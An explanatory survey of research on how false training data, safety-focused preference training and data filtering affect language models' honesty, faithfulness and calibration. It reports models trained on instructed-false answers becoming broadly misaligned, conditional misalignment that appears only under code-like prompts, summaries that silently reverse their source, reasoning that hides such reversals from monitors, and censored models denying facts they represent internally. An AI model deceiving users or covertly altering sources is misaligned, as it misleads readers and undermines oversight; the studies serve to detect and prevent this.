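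In both cases they again removed the instructions before training. This left everyday questions, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris from London, with answers that assumed Britain was in the EU.

After training, the researchers used a probe to measure how much belief in the true fact had survived:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / *s*

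The scores come from the probe, and *s* is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated statements. The value is positive if the true version still scores higher and negative if the false version has replaced it.

Every model stated the false fact when asked, but the models differed in how much they believed it. Among those trained on instructed-false answers, models that kept more of their belief in the truth were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. The main exception was a fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the remaining belief in the truth would predict.

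The immersive-false answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Most models trained on them had negative surviving belief, so they had largely accepted the false version. A model that comes to believe Remain won is less truthful but can still be honest. If it instead says Remain won while still representing Leave as the winner, it has learned to say things it doesn't believe, and this behavior seems to spread to other subjects.

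The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. A correlation across 12 facts can't show that surviving belief causes the misconduct. The comparison between the two sets of answers is closer to a proper test, because the researchers controlled the framing, but the framing may have changed more than belief. At the same level of surviving belief, the instructed-false answers still caused more misalignment. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89.3% of the time. A model told to answer incorrectly may write slightly differently, and the trained model could be learning from that difference.

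The researchers also tested only Qwen and Gemma models and trained them only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They didn't test pretraining, where a false page is one of billions and the model may not yet have learned the truth the page contradicts.

### What the safety filters flagged

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two harmlessness filters on answers about seven of the false facts. One was Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and the other was GPT-4o, instructed to score harm. For comparison, they also ran both filters on good and bad advice about medicine and money.

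| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (highest rate for any set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |

Llama Guard flagged nothing in most sets of false facts, but it flagged almost half of the prudent financial advice, apparently because of the topic. A curator who relied on it would therefore delete much sound advice and keep nearly all of the false answers that misaligned the model. GPT-4o judged the advice much better but was just as poor at catching the false facts. Both filters were working as intended when they passed these, since a false statement about a referendum isn't harmful by any ordinary standard. An accuracy filter that compared the claim with an encyclopedia would have caught it.

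The team also tried a method based on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. They fed each set of answers to the original model and measured how far its activity moved along eight of these directions. False answers scored higher than true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method was sensitive to falsehood. But the two framings had similar scores on most traits, and the researchers couldn't tell from the scores which set would cause more misalignment.

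Setting a threshold would also be difficult. In the earlier experiment with five levels of wrongness, dishonesty scores rose with wrongness within each subject, but even very wrong sports answers scored below zero. A threshold that worked for trivia could let all the false sports answers through.

### How much false data does it take?

These experiments used training sets in which every answer was wrong, but a real set would contain far fewer errors. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a set of 6,000 and found mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The "toxic persona" feature was more active when only 5% of answers were bad, a level at which the model still passed the misalignment test. A developer who monitored that feature might notice a problem before it affected the model's answers.

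Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally*, found an effect at a much lower share of bad examples. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. Mixing in bad examples equal to 1% of an ordinary fine-tuning set lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% compared with the original model, and by over 30% compared with fine-tuning on the ordinary data alone. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 8%.

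The two thresholds aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues looked for malicious or illegal suggestions, whereas Hu and colleagues looked for any willingness to contradict a belief under pressure, which probably appears sooner. The 1% figure also comes from training on bad medical advice, much of which a harmlessness filter would catch, so it is better evidence about what happens when the filter misses a few examples than about harmless falsehoods.

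Hu and colleagues tested wrong mathematics only in training sets that contained nothing else, and the results were mixed. On one part of MASK, Llama's honesty score was 34.3 after wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. On another part, its score was higher after wrong mathematics. On a second benchmark, the deception rate was 24.0% after correct mathematics, 24.3% after subtly wrong mathematics and 31.1% after severely wrong mathematics.

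Diluting bad data may also hide its effects instead of removing them. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers like Python code. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because the misaligned answers appear only when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

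Later training on good examples helped more. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each, which removed nearly all of its misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good examples, after which misconduct remained in only 0.41% of answers to prompts that resembled code.

All of these mixtures contained harmful material. Dubiński and colleagues came closest to testing harmless falsehoods with a dataset they called Obvious Lies, which also supplied the trivia questions for *Knowingly Wrong*. Its answers include the claims that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun and that the Korean War began in 1776. During training, every example carried an instruction to answer trivia questions incorrectly and everything else truthfully. The instruction was meant to account for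 the errors, so that the model wouldn't treat them as its normal behavior.

It worked only in part. The instruction told GPT-4.1 to answer truthfully when a question wasn't trivia. When the researchers used the same instruction with such questions, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own lies and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own lies, it showed no misalignment under two similar instructions, including one that asked for correct answers.

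### Falsehoods planted on purpose

Some researchers deliberately put false documents into training data. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of dangerous biology could remove the accurate papers and then add false ones, so that anyone trying to restore the knowledge would first have to overcome the errors. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the models they had trained on filtered text.

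They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the last part of training.

The false documents slightly slowed the models' relearning of the removed knowledge but gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on a multiple-choice test. They also note that each document had errors unrelated to those in the others, which may have kept the models from forming a consistent false belief.

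In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had much more success with false documents that supported one another. For each false fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then turned the description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

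One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how deeply the model believed this, the team asked it for the right temperature, had it write software for a smart oven, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that it had just trained on something false, and had a second model argue with it for four turns.

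For most of the false facts, the models applied the belief in tasks that never mentioned it, defended it in the debates, and represented it internally much as they represented true facts. Putting the false fact in the prompt also changed the model's behavior, but the model abandoned the belief when someone challenged it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains worked better than prompting alone, though the model still gave up the beliefs in long arguments.

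The method was less effective for implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims, ranging from recent events that the model couldn't know about to violations of basic science. The plausible ones included a technical falsehood about how Roman concrete repairs itself, and the least plausible included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

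These results help explain why the false capitals had so little effect on decisions. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short statements that followed fixed templates, and the models learned the answer but little of what follows from it. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was a main reason their false facts spread to other tasks. O'Brien and colleagues' documents probably lacked consistency, since they had no shared story.

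The test may also have contributed to the failure. The filtered models already did no better than guessing when they couldn't see the options, so false documents could push the score much lower only if they taught the specific wrong answers listed on the test. A model could therefore have absorbed a lot of false biology without a drop in its score.

Even if this method worked, a student who asked the model an innocent question about a virus would get a confident false answer. *Knowingly Wrong* suggests that if the false biology was too implausible to replace what the model had already learned, training on it might also make the model less honest about other things. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues haven't tested training on synthetic documents, so it isn't yet clear whether that risk applies to this method.

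## Does rewarding harmless answers over accurate ones make a model less honest?

Training on wrong answers can make a model less honest. Few developers would do this on purpose, but preference training can still reward false answers when annotators who are mainly looking for harm choose a bland or false answer over an accurate one.

### One preference pair

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a research report, and the report concludes that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. The conclusion is false and dangerous, because sleeping on the back lowers the risk of sudden infant death. An accurate summary still has to repeat it, since the user asked what the report concludes. An annotator who worries that a parent might follow the advice could prefer any of these answers to the plain accurate summary:

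| Preferred answer | What the model could learn |
|---|---|
| "I can't summarize this report." | To withhold the conclusion openly |
| "The report makes some claims about how infants should sleep." | To hedge until the conclusion disappears |
| "The report concludes that infants should sleep on their backs." | To assert something false about the report |
| "The report concludes that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Medical advice is the opposite: put them on their backs." | To report accurately and add a warning |

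The answer claiming that the report recommends sleeping on the back contains correct advice and would pass a harmlessness filter, but the report does not recommend this.

DPO turns the annotator's choice into a number that training then reduces:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability the model currently gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before preference training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. The formula doesn't depend on whether either answer is true, so if the preferred summary is false and becomes ten times as likely, while the accurate one becomes a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 (with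 β at 0.1).

The model could also generalize from one pair in different ways. It could learn to correct dangerous advice, to correct any false claim, or to avoid the subject of infants. Which of these it learns depends on the rest of the training data.

Some developers train a reward model on such pairs, then use it to score new answers. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. Those trained only for harmlessness did worse on tests where answering is better than refusing. But training for harmlessness improved results on tests that penalize answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. So a preference for harmless answers can encourage a model to withhold information without encouraging it to say false things.

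### Summaries that reverse their source

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested how models handle requests like the one about the infant sleep report. They measured faithfulness, meaning whether a model either reports what a source says or tells the reader that it has departed from the source. Faithfulness differs from truthfulness because a faithful summary of a false document is also false.

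The team built 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ in only one claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one version and contradicts it in the other. Each document presents the claim as the conclusion of a large study, so that a model has no obvious reason to doubt it. In 386 pairs the claim relates to safety, such as whether vaccines alter human DNA or whether an ethnic group is lazy. Another 248 pairs cover mathematics and harmless facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The remaining 306 cover contested questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages.

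The researchers asked 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from the middle of training) to summarize every document in one sentence. A judge model sorted the summaries. On a sample of 100, its division into faithful and unfaithful matched the majority of five human annotators every time. The main measure is a gap:

gap = share of faithful summaries when the model accepts the claim − share when it rejects the claim

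Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 percentage points for a version of Tulu-3 8B fine-tuned without safety data to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap averaged 30.7 points for safety-related claims, 16.8 for mathematics and harmless facts, and about zero for contested questions. Models seem to alter a claim only when it contradicts something they have firmly learned. That may be why bigger models often had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

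For four models the researchers could follow the gap through training:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The kind of failure changed too. Before DPO, Tulu-3 70B faithfully summarized 90.9% of the safety-related documents it disagreed with and reversed 6.2%, reporting the opposite conclusion without any sign of a change. After DPO, it faithfully summarized 36.3% and reversed 46.9%. Hedging, which at least hints at disagreement, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

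In a typical reversal, the document claimed that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, but GPT-4o wrote in its summary that an international study had found no evidence of such harm.

Asking the models to reason before summarizing widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Monitoring that reasoning also wouldn't reliably reveal altered claims. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning most often discussed the document's structure or style without mentioning whether the claim was true.

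Claude Sonnet reasoned more openly. It usually argued that the document was misinformation, and its summary then often treated the document as fake or satirical. Under this prompt, only 10.3% of its summaries were faithful when it rejected the claim, and only 42.4% when it accepted the claim. Its suspicion was justified in one sense, because the researchers had invented all the studies.

### Unfaithful or dishonest?

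The gap is a poor measure of honesty because it counts open and hidden departures from the source equally. A refusal leaves the reader without a summary but doesn't mislead them about the document. Claude Sonnet had the largest gap, but when asked directly to summarize safety-related documents it disagreed with, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the document's position only 1.3% of the time. Refusals made up more than half of all its unfaithful responses.

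How the researchers scored corrections is also debatable. They counted a summary as unfaithful if it was followed by "However, the correct value is 0.14", but as faithful if it was followed by a separate note that the claim contradicts standard theory. A reader would learn much the same from both. The cases where Tulu reversed a claim without noting the change matter more to the question of honesty than any model's overall gap.

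A silent reversal could even be an honest mistake, since a model that expects "backs" might misread "stomachs", as a hurried human reader might. One test suggests that some models had read the claim correctly. When the researchers told the models to report only what the document stated, GPT-4o faithfully summarized 96.1% of the claims it rejected, up from 78.6%, and DeepSeek-V3 faithfully summarized 97.0%, up from 83.2%. Tulu-3 70B after DPO rose only from 65.5% to 77.2%. Either it misread more documents or its training was harder to override with an instruction.

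The team also found that removing a single component of Gemma-3 27B's internal activity made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful, so the original claim must still have been available to the model. This is weak evidence about models in general, because the team had selected the documents, and the change repaired only 4 of 6 cases under a different scoring method.

Results on real documents were less alarming. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When the models were asked directly for a summary, between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful, but only two of all 4,592 responses reversed the post's meaning without saying so. Most of the unfaithful summaries hedged, for instance by writing that the post "alleges" or "claims" something, though "claims" may well be accurate for an anonymous Reddit post.

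The Reddit test didn't include Tulu-3, but it did include Llama 3.1 70B, which, with the constructed documents, had reversed its position on 27.5% of the safety-related claims it had rejected. The high reversal rates therefore seem to depend on documents that state a false claim with great authority, and they shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use.

### How much does safety data explain?

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference pairs like the one about infant sleep cause the problem. If annotators mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as worse, the model learns that repeating such a claim is penalized more than misreporting it.

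To test the role of safety data, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu 3 fine-tuning and preference data, with and without the safety-related examples. A judge model identified answers that refused, warned or softened something for safety reasons. The researchers removed these and repeated some of the other examples, so that the amount of training stayed the same. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

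| Claims and training stage | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related, after fine-tuning | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Safety-related, after DPO | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Mathematics and harmless facts, after DPO | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| All claims, after DPO | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data lowered the final gap on safety-related claims by 7.5 points, or about a fifth. Over all claims, it lowered the gap by 1.6 points, which could be chance. The removal clearly had other effects, since the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. DPO widened the overall gap almost as much without safety data (11.5 points) as with it (12.1).

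The researchers' figures show that safety training contributes to unfaithfulness on safety-related subjects, but about four-fifths of the gap on those subjects remains without it. This supports a weaker claim than the researchers make when they call safety training "a primary driver."

Training that rewards accuracy may explain the rest. Annotators generally prefer true answers, so a model may learn to state the truth even when the user has asked what a false document says. That would explain why models also "correct" false mathematics, where there is no harm to avoid. On this view, the silent reversals happen more because the model states what is true instead of what the source says than because it puts harmlessness above accuracy.

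The team's measurements of Tulu 3's reward model only partly fit this idea. They gave the reward model pairs of ready-made answers, one faithful to the document and one not, and recorded how often it scored the faithful answer higher:

| Subject of the false or contested claim | Faithful answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 23.1% |
| Health and safety | 50.0% |
| Direct prejudice against a group | 93.9% |
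| Harder mathematics | 95.7% |
| Contested questions (all) | 97.4% |

The reward model penalized faithful summaries of a claim that the Sun orbits the Earth more than faithful summaries of prejudice, the opposite of what we would expect if its scores mainly reflected harm avoidance. But if its scores simply reflected truth, it should also have favored corrected mathematics, and it didn't, perhaps because it failed to detect the errors.

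When the researchers used summaries that models had actually written, the reward model slightly favored the unfaithful ones on safety-related subjects, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think it was rewarding fluent corrections for their quality.

The researchers also reversed the labels. They trained the pre-DPO version of Tulu-3 8B on 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was always the preferred one. Its gap was then 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of the version that had gone through Tulu's usual DPO.

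But the model's gap on the same prompt was only 6.3 points before any DPO. The new pairs prevented most of the usual increase without narrowing the original gap. The increase may have been smaller simply because such a small training set changed the model less. The team didn't measure how the new labels affected safety or general ability.

Preference training does not always make models less honest. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) studied everyday trade-offs, such as rounding the time or leaving out details to help a listener. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, improved both honesty and helpfulness. An answer about the time isn't dangerous, so annotators had no safety reason to penalize the accurate version. According to *Prioritization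 First, Principles Second* (2025), whether helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness inherently conflict is still debated.

### The case for correcting a dangerous claim

One argument for changing what a dangerous document says is that it can protect people. A parent who reads a faithful summary of the infant sleep report might act on it. If the model instead writes that infants should sleep on their backs, the parent gets good advice and the child is safer. Someone who cares about outcomes could reasonably ask why accuracy about a bad report should matter more than the child's safety.

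Zahraei and colleagues say the answer depends on the request. The model should intervene when a user asks whether to drink bleach, but when a user asks what a document claims, it should report the claim and may add that the claim is wrong. They don't want models to pass on harmful instructions, but they object to changing a document covertly because that takes away the reader's chance to judge it.

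Disclosing the change is also safer. A nurse might use a model to check a clinic's leaflets for bad advice. If the model silently changes "stomachs" to "backs" in its summary, the nurse approves the leaflet and the next parent reads the original advice. An accurate summary with a warning helps both the nurse and a parent who reads only the summary.

The main question is whether readers heed such warnings. If many skip the note and remember the claim, a silent correction would protect some parents better. The experiments can't settle this because they measured what models wrote, not what readers then believed. But an open refusal would also keep the dangerous claim from the parent, without telling anyone something false about the report.

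Developers can also remove this kind of disclosure by accident. GPT-4o became more faithful when instructed to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of its own. Gemma-3 12B had often restated prejudiced claims faithfully and then added a disclaimer. Given the same instruction, it dropped the disclaimers, and its share of faithful summaries on those subjects fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

### Models that deny true political facts

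A developer may also reject an accurate answer for political reasons. The supposed harm is different, but a model that learns to avoid the answer will likewise refuse, hedge or give a false answer.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied open models from Chinese developers, which often avoid or deny facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The team checked the models' answers to 90 questions against more than 1,500 facts. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3-32B replied that the Chinese government had always been committed to protecting them.

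The researchers picked questions that Qwen3-32B answered especially badly, so their results don't measure how often it gives false answers in general. But they show that the models have learned more facts than their answers usually include. Qwen3-32B sometimes answered the same kinds of questions truthfully. A smaller Qwen model gave 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. That rose to 73% after the model was fine-tuned on examples of honest behavior unrelated to the censored subjects.

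The models could also often recognize their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's answer as if another model had written it, the model judged whether the answer was true almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. Probes could detect many of the false answers. The researchers trained the probes on statements about other subjects, pairing each statement once with an instruction to be accurate and once with an instruction to be inaccurate.

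Asking a model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate was less reliable. The smaller model labeled its answers inaccurate more often when they were truthful than when they were untruthful.

This is better evidence of dishonesty than the altered summaries, because several tests indicate that the models represent the truth while stating something else. It's weaker evidence about the cause, because the study doesn't identify which stage of training caused this, and preference pairs are only one possibility. Filtering the facts out of pretraining can't explain it, since a model couldn't reveal facts it had never learned.

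In an earlier paper, *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment*, Huang and Tang (2024) looked for the same conflict in ordinary safety training. They measured "honesty scores" from the internal activity of two Llama 2 chat models and a Mistral model. The scores were much lower when the models gave harmless responses to dangerous requests than when they gave ordinary helpful answers. Huang and Tang concluded that models learn refusal as a form of lying.

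The scores don't fully support that conclusion. "I can't tell you how to build a bomb" is false if it means that the model doesn't know how, but true if it means that the model's rules forbid an answer. The scores might also reflect refusal itself, even when the refusal contains nothing untrue. But Huang and Tang found that artificially raising the scores made the models produce more harmful answers, so honesty and refusal are connected inside these models.

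*A tension between two prosaic alignment subgoals*, a forum post, predicts that methods for drawing out what a model really believes could also draw out dangerous information that its developer had trained it to withhold. The Qwen experiments make this plausible, since fine-tuning for honesty in general recovered facts about subjects that the fine-tuning never mentioned.

### Withholding and deceiving

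An open refusal and a false summary both keep the dangerous claim from the reader, but only the refusal shows the reader that something is missing and gives them a reason to look for it elsewhere.

A hedged answer can be honest or misleading. "The report makes some claims about how infants should sleep" is true, and a reader will probably notice that it gives no conclusion. "The report stresses the importance of safe sleep for infants" may also be true, but it suggests that the report gives sound advice. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that being honest takes more than not being insincere. By that standard, an annotator can't approve an answer merely because every sentence in it is true.

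*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which helped establish "helpful, honest and harmless" as goals for AI assistants, argues that honesty can be reduced to the other two because people value honesty. If so, an annotator who calls the false summary harmless has left out the harm of deceiving the person who asked.

Companies' published rules can guide such labels, but they don't always address the case directly. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI promises "further transparency when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways", including changes made because of local laws. Under that rule, OpenAI could still restrict a political subject, but it would have to tell the public if the restriction was significant. The rule concerns disclosure, so it doesn't determine which of two summaries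 an annotator should prefer.

An August 18, 2026 update to the document clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This guidance would apply most directly if a parent who believed stomach sleeping was safest for infants asked which mattress was best for it. The parent who asks for a summary has assumed nothing false. The false claim is in the report, so an annotator would still need a rule for reporting what sources claim.

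Reflection ranks safety above accuracy, so an annotator who follows it could reject the plain summary as unsafe. Accuracy would still decide between the remaining answers, so an accurate summary with a warning would rank above the false one. If the annotator thinks the accurate summary is too risky even with a warning, they could choose an open refusal, which is as safe as the false summary and doesn't deceive anyone.

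## What happens to a model's calibration?

A wrong answer does less damage when the model gives it with low confidence, because that can prompt a user or a screening program to check it. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points, and nothing in the stated confidence flags the 40 wrong answers for checking.

Confidence varies from answer to answer, so researchers group answers of similar confidence into bins and average the gaps:

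calibration error = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *m* − average confidence in bin *m*|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. If the same model also gives 100 answers with 50% confidence and gets 50 right, that bin has no gap, and the calibration error over all 200 answers is 15 points.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without any knowledge of the subject. If it assigns a probability of 25% to every option on a four-option exam, its calibration is perfect because a quarter of the options are correct.

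A filtering decision could raise calibration error in two ways. Deleting true text may lead the model to guess confidently, as the filtered models did when they gave fluent but false medical answers, and keeping false text may make the model confident in the error. After a deletion, the model might instead spread its probability over many possible answers, in which case its low confidence would be appropriate. A myth repeated on every page is a greater risk to calibration, since nothing in the training data contradicts it.

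### Why facts seen once produce errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model would state falsehoods even if all its training data were true. Their argument about pretraining has four steps:

1. Any language model can double as a classifier of true and false statements. Mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and count a statement as "true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability.
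2. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must be giving probability to false statements, so it will sometimes produce them. Roughly, the rate of false statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate.
3. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing in a stranger's name reveals their birthday, so a model that has never read the date can't tell the right one from the 364 wrong ones.
4. Facts that appear only once show how many are missing. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new.

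So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose fact appears once, *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ measures miscalibration. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and calibration is perfect, the bound for birthdays is about 18%.

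Pretraining tends to keep δ, which measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, small. If the model's probabilities for statements above that threshold were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce its loss, so training should already have done so. This is a weak kind of calibration, and a model can have it and still produce many false statements.

A harmlessness filter changes how often each fact appears. In a hypothetical corpus, 10% of statements contain a fact that appears only once, 40% contain one that appears twice, and 50% contain one that appears ten times. If a filter deletes half of the statements at random, about 30% of the remaining statements contain a fact that appears only once. In a large enough corpus, the minimum error rate would roughly triple.

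The theorem assumes that users ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training data covers them. This limits how well it applies to real filters, which don't delete at random. If a filter removes nearly everything about overdoses, those facts are no longer counted, and the bound no longer covers questions about them.

The theory also defines a fact oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts anything the source of the training documents contains as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on the filtered corpus would be hallucinating if it correctly warned about paracetamol and the liver, but not if it repeated the myth about the Great Wall.

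A curator could still use the bound without training a model. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the bound can be used to estimate a well-calibrated model's rate of false statements from simple statistics of the training data, so the curator could compare the share of once-seen facts before and after filtering.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often facts repeated in the training data. In simple word-pair models trained on film facts, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, and miscalibration rose too. Small transformer models fine-tuned on invented biographies also made more false statements when more of the facts appeared only once.

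They then deliberately made one of the transformers overconfident by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in training. Its miscalibration rose, but its false statements fell by about 40% because it now mostly generated facts it had learned well. A curator who looked only at calibration would have rejected a change that reduced false statements. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse, and early repetition reduced their false statements by only 8% to 10%.

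### How later training makes models overconfident

OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five pairs of open models. The study asked each model 22,267 factual questions and measured its confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

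A calibrated model should be wrong in at most 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence or more. The last two columns, which follow from the researchers' counts, show how often the models were wrong in that range:

| Model | Calibration error after pretraining | After all training | Wrong at 95%+ confidence after pretraining | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.7 points | 37.8 points | 3.9% | 24.8% |
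| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 40.0 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 26.2 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.7 | 26.4 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 37.1 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The fully trained models also answered fewer questions correctly, but that explains only part of the change in calibration. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by 10.7 points, while its calibration error rose by 28.1. Chat formatting explains another part, but without it the fully trained models still made at least four times as many highly confident errors as the pretrained ones.

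Huang and colleagues tracked the change at each stage for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the Tulu 3 data. About 4% of its highly confident answers were wrong after pretraining, 8% after fine-tuning, 12% after DPO and 13% after reinforcement learning.

The researchers trace the effect of DPO to its formula. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, so training keeps pushing the model to be more confident. If an annotator preferred a safe but false answer, DPO would push the model to be more confident in the falsehood. The researchers tried capping the gap, with a lower cap where the model had been unsure. The cap removed only 2.4% of highly confident errors after one pass through the preference data, but 35.3% after eight passes, when standard DPO had produced many more of them. After eight passes, the calibration error was still 33.2 points with the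 cap, compared with 39.1 without it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that overconfidence also persists because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and the tenth gives partial credit at best. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select models that guess.

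"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain, while a model that is 95% sure would expect 0.5 points and should answer. Reflection's scoring for factual questions is equivalent to this rule with a target of 50%.

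### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Deleting text from the pretraining data could also change the effect of later fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when fine-tuning introduces facts that are new to a model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and sorted questions by whether it already knew the answers. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown.

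They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned these facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. They did little harm if training stopped before the model had learned most of them. With longer training, each tenth of the set made up of newly learned unknown facts lowered accuracy on other questions by about 0.8 points, while each tenth made up of known facts raised it by about 0.7 points.

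The model also got worse at questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. When trained only on unknown facts, it scored 95.6% on these questions if training stopped early and 55.8% if training continued to the end.

If a developer deletes pages about overdoses from the pretraining corpus and later adds carefully checked answers about overdoses to the fine-tuning set, many of those answers would contain facts that the filter had removed from pretraining. Training on them could make the model worse at other questions. Nobody has tested this combination, and Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence.

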